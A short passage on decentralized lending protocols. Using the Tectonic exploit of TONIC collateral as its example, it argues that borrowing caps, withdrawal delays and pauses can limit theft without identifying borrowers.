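A protocol can limit losses without identifying borrowers. If Tectonic had capped borrowing against TONIC at $1 million, the attacker could have borrowed no more than that against it. Caps, delays on large withdrawals and emergency pauses also inconvenience honest users, but they don't exclude anyone. They can help prevent theft, but enforcing sanctions or keeping money from an agent that has broken none of the protocol's rules would require checking who is borrowing.
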